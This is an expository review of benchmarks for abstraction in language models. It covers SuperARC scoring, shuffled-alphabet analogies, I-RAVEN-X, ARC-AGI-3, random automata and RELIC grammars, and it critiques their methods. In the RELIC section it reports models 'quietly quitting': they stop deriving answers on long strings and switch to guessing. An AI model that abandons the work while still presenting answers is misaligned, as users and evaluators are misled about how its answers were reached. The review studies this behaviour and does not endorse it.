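King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), a press statement on an early version of the study, reported that newer versions of models "occasionally performed worse than their predecessors" and suggested that developers were optimising for tests centred on human abilities. The published paper reports a decline in the most recent version of every model family except Grok, but its results table shows Grok falling too, from 0.001 to zero.

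The clearest example is the drop in score from 0.042 for ChatGPT-4.5 to zero for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4.5 answered all 100 sequences by listing the positions of the 1s, which the paper itself describes as "soft copies" without any abstraction. ChatGPT-5 got all 100 wrong. Neither model gave a single correct formula, so the drop is not evidence that ChatGPT-5 is worse at abstraction.

The drop in accuracy from 100% to zero is hard to interpret as a loss of ability, because a model only has to repeat a short string of 0s and 1s to answer correctly. ChatGPT-4o-Mini did this every time, while the larger ChatGPT-4o scored zero. These all-or-nothing results suggest that the score mainly depends on the kind of answer the prompt elicits. A model that looks for a formula and makes a mistake scores lower than one that simply repeats the string. Faults in how the examiners ran or read the answers could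 also produce repeated scores of zero. Checking the incorrect answers would show which explanation is right.

Newer models have since succeeded those in the table, but Hector Zenil, the study's senior author, said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the latest systems are no longer language models on their own, because developers connect them to symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and logic. Zenil and colleagues name Fable and Astra as examples. Zenil gave the same explanation for recent successes in mathematics, such as the solution of a 60-year-old problem for which, according to Nautilus, ChatGPT supplied the main idea.

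If developers have to add symbolic tools before a model can do well on SuperARC, that would support the authors' view of how AI should develop. But the reply makes their claim about language models hard to refute, since they can credit any success to the tools. Running the same model with and without the tools would test the claim directly.

### The reference system and the weights

The reference system in the first row of the table uses the same two-stage method that estimated complexity for the scoring and ranked the sequences by difficulty. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that it "would achieve perfect scores" and that it excels "by design", so the row gives an expected result rather than a measured one. The formula also cannot produce a score of exactly 1, because tanh only approaches 1.

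For very short strings, the method has already run the tiny programs and stored the ones that produce each string, so it can look up an answer that a language model has to work out. The method can still be useful as a standard, but its perfect score is not evidence that it is more intelligent than the models.

The paper gives three arguments for relying on the method. The first is that models fail mainly on short sequences, where the complexity estimates are most accurate. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that complexity estimates are less reliable for short sequences, which it gives as a reason to use scaled values.

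The second, and the strongest of the three, is that the conclusions rest on broad patterns rather than small differences in complexity. Whether an answer reproduces the sequence does not depend on any estimate, so the zeros would remain under a different estimation method.

The third is that the reference system leads to similar conclusions by searching through actual programs, without relying on the block estimates. However, the estimates are built from the outputs of the same kind of tiny programs, so the search is not an independent check.

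Zenil and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SuperARC, respond to the related objection that the choice of tiny programs is arbitrary. They point out that every predictor, including a neural network, favours some descriptions over others, and that an explicit choice can at least be studied. They also report that earlier work found fairly stable complexity rankings across several types of small machine, but accept that the estimates still depend on the machines and on the division into blocks.

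The weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100 affect the ranking more than the complexity estimates do. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues chose them to reward answers that do more than reproduce the input. Without the weights, ChatGPT-4o-Mini, which printed every sequence, would score 0.76 and share first place among the language models. ChatGPT-4.5 would score 0.42, Claude-3.7 0.33 and Claude-3.5 0.09.

Giving printing little credit is reasonable, but the factor of ten does not come from theory. The weights also conflict with the test's principle that shorter explanations are better. By the complexity estimate, ChatGPT-4.5's lists of positions compress the sequences less well than plain printing does, but the weights give them about five times the score.

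The team checked the scores' stability by repeatedly drawing random samples of the 100 sequences. The averages hardly changed, so the ranking does not depend on a few unusual sequences. Every sample uses the same weights and complexity estimates, so this check cannot show whether those are appropriate.

The weights are hardest to defend for short sequences without a pattern. Printing such a sequence may be the shortest correct answer in any ordinary notation, yet a model that does so would lose 99% of the credit. The KoLMogorov Test avoids this problem because its compression rate depends only on the length of a correct program.

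In their later paper, Zenil and colleagues also measure prediction against a baseline that does not depend on block estimates. This simple method predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. If a predictor combines many possible rules and gives this counting method a weight of one tenth, it can never do more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits worse than the counting method, however badly the other rules do.

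They tested 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on digit sequences generated by small programs. None stayed within the limit. After 24 digits, the best was 4.5 bits behind the counting method and the median was 36.5 bits behind. These models therefore did not predict as such a mixture of programs would, although even the largest is small by current standards.

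## Letter-string analogies with shuffled alphabets

The tests described so far make recall less useful by presenting new sequences. Researchers can also keep a well-known puzzle and change the facts it depends on. Letter-string analogies rely on alphabetical order, so researchers have given models versions that use a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2022, did better than a group of students on the ordinary puzzles but failed most kinds of shuffled ones. Some researchers conclude that the model had relied on familiar material, while others attribute the failures to an extra skill that the shuffled puzzles require.

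### One puzzle in two forms

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and must change another string the same way. Shown that abcd becomes abce, most people change ijkl to ijkm, because the example replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In the shuffled form, the prompt first gives a "fictional alphabet", and the strings follow its order. The table shows the same puzzle in both forms.

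| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the letters | a b c d e f g … | x y l k w b f z t n j r q a … |
| Example | abcd → abce | xylk → xylw |
| Question | ijkl → ? | tnjr → ? |
| Expected answer | ijkm | tnjq |
| Answer that reuses the example's new letter | ijke | tnjw |

In the shuffled form, a solver compares xylk with xylw and sees that only the last letter has changed, from k to w. In the supplied alphabet, w comes directly after k. The last letter of tnjr is r, and q comes directly after r, so the answer is tnjq. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would write tnjs.

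Twenty-six letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, so a generator will not run out of shuffled alphabets the way it soon runs out of alternations or digit increments.

The rule "replace the last letter with e" also fits the example, and it gives the answer ijke. The C-test's filter is meant to exclude items with rival rules like this, but letter-string puzzles rely on people generally agreeing about the best answer. The studies below all count one answer per puzzle as correct.

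### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
| Successor | abcd → abce |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde |
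| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

In the simplest puzzles, the second string had the same form as the first. Harder puzzles had as many as three complications, such as doubled letters (iijjkkll), reverse order (lkji) or numbers in place of letters.

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64% of the time. The advantage came mainly from the simplest puzzles. Each added complication cut GPT-3's odds by about half and the students' by about a third. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.70. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

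How language models compare with people depends on which people take part and which model is tested. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the experiment, GPT-3 scored about the same as before, but their online participants did better on the simplest puzzles than the students had. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a replication with the open model Mixtral-8x7B, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) found that the model did not outperform people on the letter strings.

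### Shuffling the alphabet

Letter-string puzzles have appeared in books and on websites for decades, so contamination was a concern. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) tested GPT-3 on puzzles in the shuffled alphabet shown above. They also doubled the step, so that xylk changed to xylb and the correct answer for tnjr was tnja. They first published their criticism in 2023 and later added results from 121 undergraduates, who did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals.

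GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right for four of the six kinds of change. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require it to supply a letter missing from the string. But its accuracy had already fallen on most kinds of puzzle when Hodel and West doubled the step and kept the ordinary alphabet, so the shuffled alphabet was not the only cause of the low scores.

Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. In February 2024 they published a first version, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed that November by a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In the longer study, they moved 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of their usual places, with seven different alphabets for each number above zero. They also made alphabets of non-letter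 symbols. In the simplest puzzles, the step was always a single letter. Every prompt included the alphabet, even when it was in the ordinary order. They tested three GPT models and 263 online participants.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets.

| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
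| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

(GPT-3's figure for one complication leaves out the symbol alphabets, on which people did much worse, so the comparison in that row flatters GPT-3.)

The main evidence comes from the simplest puzzles, where people's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabet became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet, so those results are of little use for judging the effect of shuffling.

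*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reused Lewis and Mitchell's prompts for successor puzzles and found the same decline in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The model's accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to zero with the most heavily shuffled ones, and was 15% with symbols. Each alphabet had only about 20 prompts, so 35% is about seven correct answers.

### What a comprehension check can rule out

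A model might fail a shuffled puzzle because it ignores the new alphabet or cannot use it. To test for this, Lewis and Mitchell ran comprehension checks in which they gave each model an alphabet and asked which letter comes before or after a given one. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for pairs in shuffled alphabets where at least one letter had moved from its usual place.

| Model | Next letter | Previous letter |
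|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4 could evidently read a new alphabet and find a letter's neighbours, so an inability to do this does not explain its low scores on the puzzles. That explanation is harder to rule out for GPT-3. A successor puzzle requires finding a neighbour twice, once to recognise the change in the example and once to apply it. If each step succeeds 82% of the time and the errors are independent, both succeed only 67% of the time.

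A model that passes the check may still fail the puzzle. It can pass by copying whatever follows r in the supplied alphabet, but the puzzle requires several such searches, with no intermediate results written down. The model may be able to do each search separately but not combine them. The check also names the relation ("next"), which the puzzle leaves the solver to discover. The test is meant to measure the ability to discover it, so a failure to do so would count against the model, while a failure to combine searches would not.

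A closer check would state the rule and keep the rest of the task the same. For example, the prompt could supply the shuffled alphabet and ask the model to replace the last letter of tnjr with the next letter in that alphabet. A model that can do this but fails the analogy probably has trouble finding the rule. If it fails both, the analogy score is little evidence about abstraction.

Hodel and West's own checks were weaker. They reran the puzzles with only one of the two changes, or with the ordinary alphabet written out in the prompt. They took the results as evidence of comprehension because GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but the predecessor puzzles. They also cited GPT-3's success at removing repeated letters, but that task doesn't require using the alphabet (for example, ttjqhg becomes tjqhg).

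### The dispute over counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in April 2024, after Lewis and Mitchell's first version but before the longer one, with *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a shuffled puzzle requires the solver to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, and therefore to count accurately along a list. Language models were known to count badly. On this view, the low scores reflect poor counting, and the models may still be able to reason by analogy.

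A test of the argument used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python code. GPT-4 typically used code to look up each letter's position, though nobody had told it to use code or mentioned positions. For the puzzle "qahv becomes qahm, what does kwbf become?", the program returned positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second (Python counts from zero). GPT-4 derived the rule that the last letter moves forward two places and correctly answered kwbt.

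People clearly outperformed GPT-4 without code but did not differ significantly from GPT-4 with code. The human group had 99 online participants for the one-letter step and 97 for the two-letter step. GPT-4 with code answered only ten puzzles of each kind per step size. Subtracting the errors Webb and colleagues list gives the following numbers of correct answers out of ten.

| Change | One-letter step | Two-letter step |
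|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 40 | 30 |

In the nine failures at extending by two letters, GPT-4 assumed that the step was one instead of running code to measure it. This fits the counting explanation well. The failures at fixing and sorting fit it less well, although many of them followed a valid alternative rule. In one sorting puzzle, xklyw becomes xylkw and the solver has to change hrqaj. The expected answer is jrqah, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, where h follows a. But the example also swaps the second and fourth letters, and doing the same to hrqaj gives haqrj. Such answers made up 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%), compared with 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined. Counting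 them as correct would raise GPT-4's totals to 50 and 43 out of 60, though people's scores would rise too.

The experiment has a flaw that makes it hard to credit the improvement to counting. Webb and colleagues instructed GPT-4 without code to give only the answer and no explanation. The version with code was free to reason at length before answering, and usually did. It therefore had two advantages, and the written reasoning could have helped by itself. A third condition, with reasoning but no code, would have separated them. (A later study of OpenAI's reasoning models on grid puzzles, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), examines the effects of both the amount of reasoning and access to Python.)

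Contamination probably does not explain the improvement. Hodel and West published their puzzles before GPT-4's training data cutoff, but GPT-4 with code did equally well on a new shuffled alphabet, and without code, an older GPT-4 did as badly as the newer one.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the puzzles require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that r is the twelfth letter of a shuffled alphabet to see that q comes next. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed letter-string puzzles to exclude arithmetic on letters, so solvers aren't meant to convert letters to numbers.

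They are right that the one-letter step needs only a search for a neighbour. But Hodel and West's two-letter step requires a little counting, and Webb and colleagues found that it made the puzzles harder for people as well as for GPT-4. Even without counting, a shuffled alphabet adds work, because the model has to search a list several times instead of using the order it learned in training. It is still unsettled whether this extra work explains GPT-4's failures, because neither side tested the search and the analogy in a way that would separate their effects.

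The same difficulty affects any test altered to block recall. The alteration may add a demand unrelated to the ability being tested, so a lower score could come from that demand or from a lack of the ability. Comparing models with people does not remove the problem. Hodel and West's students still found the altered puzzles easy, but searching a list may be much harder for a model that must answer at once than for a person who can glance back at it.

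Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with the last cell missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 _, the answer is 6. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out the puzzles that depend on numerical order, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, going from 81.0% to 79.2%. But when they moved the gap to a random cell, its accuracy fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%, slightly more than on the original puzzles. GPT-4 had no trouble saying where the gap was. This drop is harder to attribute to an unrelated demand, since the solver has no shuffled alphabet to consult and can see all the other cells.

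Filling a gap near the start requires applying a rule backwards, which seems to be harder for models even with familiar material. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models largely solved ordinary successor puzzles after two demonstrations but did poorly on predecessor puzzles. One of them, Gemma, gave the correct preceding letter only 23.6% of the time, although it always got the unchanged last letter right.

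### Reasoning models and wider matrices

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appear to have no published scores on shuffled-alphabet puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell left them out because the original claim concerned models that answer immediately. Current frontier models would probably solve nearly all the simple puzzles, since GPT-4 with code solved 19 of 20 successor items in 2024.

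Researchers have tested reasoning models on a related kind of generated puzzle. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, built a generator of matrix puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. Each cell contains three numbers that stand for the shape, size and colour of an object. In this invented example with small numbers, the solver has to find the last cell:

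| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (2, 7, 4) | (8, 7, 4) | (5, 7, 4) |
| Row 2 | (5, 1, 6) | (2, 1, 6) | (8, 1, 6) |
| Row 3 | (8, 3, 9) | (5, 3, 9) | ? |

The first number takes the values 2, 5 and 8 once in each row, and the other two stay the same within a row, so the answer is (2, 3, 9). The solver picks it from eight options. The other rules are a steady increase or decrease, and arithmetic, in which one cell is the sum or difference of the others in its row.

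The answer options can provide a shortcut. In RAVEN, an earlier generated set, each wrong option differed from the right one in a single attribute, so a solver could find the answer without looking at the matrix by choosing the most common value of each attribute among the options. I-RAVEN-X avoids this by using two values for each attribute and offering all eight combinations.

To make memorised puzzles less useful, Camposampiero and colleagues widened the rows from three cells to ten and the range of values from 10 to 1,000. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the earlier I-RAVEN puzzles and the widest new ones. The arithmetic columns count only the attributes that follow the arithmetic rule.

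| Model | I-RAVEN, whole puzzle | I-RAVEN, arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X, whole puzzle | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0 | 45.0 | 74.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 92.6 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 65.8 |

A solver can get a fairly good overall score without knowing one of the rules. GPT-4 scored 76.6% even though it almost never got the arithmetic right, and the generator's design explains why. Two of the three attributes can follow the arithmetic rule, each with a probability of one quarter, and a guess between the two available values is right half the time. A solver that knows every other rule and guesses at arithmetic therefore gets each of these attributes right with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8, and the whole puzzle right with probability (7/8)², or 76.6%.

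Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, generalise much better than the other two models. The reasoning models' average arithmetic accuracy fell from 80.5% to 63.0%, while that of the other two fell from 59.3% to 4.4%. The reasoning models probably do generalise better, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Their sample prompts include the eight options, so guessing gives about 50% on arithmetic, while the other models apparently had to produce the number without seeing the options. Corrected for guessing, accuracy on the widest puzzles is about 20% for o3-mini and 32% for R1. The wider puzzles also test calculation as well as rule-finding, because adding nine numbers of up to three digits is harder than adding two single digits.

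The generator can also simulate imperfect perception. It can add as many as ten irrelevant random numbers to each cell, and it can replace a value such as 917 with a list of probabilities: 21% for 916, 53% for 917 and 26% for 918. The next table gives the percentage of whole puzzles solved at the strongest settings, with o3-mini at medium effort.

| Condition | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
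| No uncertainty | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Ten irrelevant numbers | 69.8 | 77.0 |
| Probabilities | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Both | 17.0 | 23.2 |

With both changes, the models scored close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Camposampiero and colleagues interpret this as a failure to reason under uncertainty, but say the more complex prompts may also have contributed. The true value always has a probability above 50%, so a solver can simply use the most probable number without weighing the others. For o3-mini, the token limit may also have contributed. It averaged 18,482 tokens with a limit of 25,000, and the scoring counted a missing answer as the first option. The limit is less likely to explain R1's drop, since R1 averaged only 7,147 tokens.

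### A current parallel: ARC-AGI-3

How a test is run can add an unintended demand even when the items stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that people designed by hand rather than generated from templates. A model receives no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The organiser, ARC Prize (2026), keeps some games hidden to prevent memorisation.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that uses features from its developer, OpenAI. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes that the model keeps. The other set-up preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is nearly as large when both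 set-ups use the highest level, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6%.

OpenAI had described the problem in July 2026, when testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show an effect in the same direction. The standard score partly measures how well a model copes with a limited record of its earlier reasoning and moves. That skill is useful, and a common set-up makes models from different developers easier to compare, but it is separate from the ability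 to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

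## Randomly drawn formal languages: generating the rule as well as the item

Shuffling the alphabet or using a new pair of letters can leave a puzzle's rule as familiar as before. Alternation, counting and "next in the list" are common in ordinary text, so a model may have learned them in training and only need to recognise which one applies. Some researchers therefore draw the rule itself at random, using formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a precise rule, such as all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. A generator can draw such rules as easily as letters, and a program can check every answer.

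### A machine with three states

A finite automaton is an imaginary machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It is in one of a fixed number of states, and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and a string belongs to the machine's language if the machine ends in an accepting state after reading it.

Gupta and colleagues give the example of an automaton in which the letters a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2. Its state is the remainder when the sum so far is divided by 3, and it starts in state 0.

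| Current state | Next state after a | After b | After c | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

The string cbbc takes the machine through states 2, 0, 1 and 0, so it belongs to the language. The string bcab does not belong, because it takes the machine through states 1, 0, 0 and 1. Appending c or bb to bcab would return the machine to state 0, so both are valid continuations.

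A solver who sees only the verdicts (1 for "belongs", 0 for "does not") cannot always tell which state the machine is in. After a verdict of 0, the machine could be in state 1 or state 2. If the next letter is b, the verdict is 0 from state 1 but 1 from state 2, so the solver needs to consider earlier letters. Gupta and colleagues chose three states because with only two, one accepting and one non-accepting, the solver could always identify the state from the verdict.

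### Finding a random rule from examples

Their generator randomly picks a starting state and a next state for each of the nine combinations of state and letter. It makes each state accepting with probability one half. It discards the automaton if all the states are accepting, if none are, or if the machine can never reach one of its states.

Gupta and colleagues set two tasks. In the continuation task, the model sees 30 ten-letter strings that belong to the language and the first five letters of a new string. It must add one to five letters, and any valid continuation counts as correct. In the verdict task, the model sees 30 letters, with a verdict after each of the first 29, and must give the verdict for the 30th.

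They compared the models with several simple programs. The n-gram programs, the copying baselines already mentioned, match the last n − 1 symbols. Another ignores the new string and adds an ending common in the examples. A brute-force program tries every three-state automaton, keeps those that fit the examples and takes a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Continuation | Verdict |
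|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Common ending | 84.7 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Random letters, or always the same verdict | 53.3 | 68.9 |

All the language models scored below the 4-gram program on both tasks, and none did better at continuation than the program that adds a common ending. The figures for Claude, o3-mini and GPT-5 come from only 30 automata each and could be off by about three to six points.

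In a separate check, Gupta and colleagues stated a rule ("ab, then one or more copies of abc") and asked models whether short strings followed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5 made no mistakes. They could therefore read the strings and apply this simple rule when it was in the prompt, although they were poor at finding rules from examples.

The main prompts did not mention automata. When Gupta and colleagues told GPT-5 that a three-state automaton had produced the verdicts and asked it to reason step by step, its score on the verdict task rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, which matches brute force and is clearly better than the 6-gram program. For o3-mini, the most helpful prompt described the automaton as a house with three rooms and raised its score from 74.7% to 92.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gained little or nothing from such hints. On the continuation task, even GPT-5's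 best score, 87.5%, was below the 4-gram program's.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generalise to entirely new language problems. The results with hints support a narrower conclusion, at least for GPT-5, which could find a random rule once it was told what kind of rule to look for. The brute-force program has the same hint built in, but the n-gram programs do not, so GPT-5's failure to match the n-gram programs without a hint is a real weakness.

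Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the weaker models, was given the version of the remainder automaton with rooms. It found that the letter a never changes the verdict and that b or c after a verdict of 1 always leads to 0. These two facts are enough to answer about five ninths of the items, and Claude got 93.5% of those right. On the rest, which depend on the hidden state, it scored 43.8%, worse than guessing. The team read 60 of its explanations, and none described the rule as a sum.

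### RELIC: applying a stated grammar

A finite automaton cannot check whether a string of any length consists of some number of as followed by the same number of bs, because it would need a separate state for every possible count. A context-free grammar can define this language. It is a list of rules for replacing one category with other categories or with symbols, starting from the category S. Five rules are enough here:

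- S → A B
- S → A T
- T → S B
- A → a
- B → b

The string aabb comes from the steps S → A T → A S B → A A B B → aabb. Each further use of the second and third rules adds another a and another b. Context-free grammars can describe nesting, such as brackets within brackets or clauses within clauses, and programmers use them to define the syntax of programming languages.

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, released in 2025, with a final version in 2026) draws grammars of this form at random. The prompt contains the whole grammar and a string, and the model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. Because the model does not have to find the rule, RELIC tests whether it can apply unfamiliar rules, not abstraction in the sense used so far.

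There are many more grammars to draw from than three-state automata. Gupta and colleagues count only 78,786 three-state automata and acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a model has never seen a given one. Three categories and three symbols already allow at least 2³⁰ grammars, or about a billion, according to *RELIC*'s appendix. Many of these differ only in the names of their categories, but the test uses far larger grammars.

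The test set has 200 grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules that produce categories and fewer than 500 that produce symbols. The strings have up to 50 symbols. The next table averages each model's accuracy on strings that belong to the language with its accuracy on strings that do not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4 |
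| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |

Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy dropped quickly once strings reached 5 to 15 symbols, depending on the model, and every model was close to chance on the largest grammars. Balancing valid and invalid strings matters because GPT-4.1-mini accepted nearly all the longest strings, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings of any length.

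Petty and colleagues also found that the GPT-4.1 models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but increasingly guessed on longer ones from irrelevant features, such as the string's length. GPT-5 classified the responses by strategy, and its labels matched the researchers' on 83% of a sample of 62.

The length of the models' responses also changed at about the same point. Responses grew more slowly than the strings, peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length and then became shorter. The standard method for this problem, by contrast, checks every way of splitting every substring in two. For a string of ℓ symbols, that makes (ℓ³ − ℓ)/6 splits, or 20 for 5 symbols and 20,825 for 50.

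Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting" and infer that o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, also switched to guessing. Short responses alone would not prove this, since a solver can sometimes reject a string quickly, for example if no rule produces its first symbol in the right place. But accuracy was also close to chance, so guessing is the most likely explanation.

### When longer items are harder

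A drop in accuracy on longer strings does not show that a model has failed to understand the rule. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Its chance of success therefore falls to one half after

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show how a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. It also finds that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks.

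Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, tested execution separately by giving models the complete table of an automaton to follow. They compared two automata with 80 table entries each. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was always right with 40 states and 2 possible actions, but only about half the time with 2 states and 40 actions. The number of states was evidently not the main problem. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble picking the right entry from 40 similar ones. Smaller models also became less accurate after earlier mistakes, even when the scoring allowed for the wrong state they had started from.

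Finding the right entry also seems to be a problem in translation between invented languages. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models a grammar that defines two languages and a sentence to translate from one into the other. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules. Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, so GPT-5 could apply the rules for rearranging a sentence. The models' most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated. GPT-5's accuracy also depended on the script, and the model nearly always failed when the invented words used Hebrew letters with vowel marks. A long word list and an unusual script therefore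 lower the score without making the grammar more abstract.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents *ChomskyBench*, a set of 115 tasks covering languages from those a finite automaton can recognise to those that require a general-purpose computer. Models did worse on the more complex languages. Accuracy kept improving with more computation and showed no firm ceiling, but reliable answers would have required an impractical amount of it. Dong and colleagues therefore attribute the models' limits to inefficiency, which fits the view that much of the difficulty lies in carrying out many steps.

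A designer can separate the two kinds of difficulty by varying the length of the items while keeping the rule fixed, then varying the rule at a fixed length. Tests that require a model to find the rule can also keep the strings short. *InductionBench* (2025), for example, tests whether models can find the rule that turns one string into another, given enough examples to determine it. It varies the length of the rule's shortest description separately from the number of examples.

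### Trivial items and rules that nobody uses

Random rules are often easier than they look. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes a sample verdict-task item that ends in the letter b. All ten earlier bs have the verdict 1, as do 26 of the 29 letters with a verdict. A program can therefore get the item right by always answering 1 or by looking only at the last letter.

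The n-gram programs' high scores suggest that many of the random automata are like this, and that the last few symbols usually determine the answer. The remainder automaton is harder because no recent letter or group of letters determines the state. Claude, a Mistral model and the 6-gram program all did worse on it than on the average random automaton, even though it is one of the few with a familiar meaning. As with Symbolic Pattern Completion, a designer could discard anything a copying program solves.

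In RELIC, a string's length alone can reveal whether it belongs to the language, because some grammars cannot produce strings of every length. Petty, Hu and colleagues therefore rebalanced the valid and invalid strings in their analysis. They made the invalid strings by choosing symbols at random, which often produces obvious misfits. Their software can instead make small changes to valid strings, and they recommend this harder version for stronger models.

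It is less clear whether scores on random rules measure useful abilities. People rarely need to learn a random three-state automaton, and the grammars of real languages are not random lists of rules. Petty, Hu and colleagues argue that RELIC resembles following a long set of instructions. They report that models that coped with longer strings generally did better on four established benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. But the comparison covers only eight models of very different sizes, so differences in general ability alone could explain this pattern.

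### Newer models and the use of code

Models released in 2026 appear to have no published scores on RELIC or the random automata. The RELIC results date from April and May 2025, and current frontier models would probably do much better. A model that can run code could solve every RELIC item by writing a standard parser, a short program that many textbooks describe. Petty, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that success may depend on already knowing such methods, since a new grammar does not make the task new.

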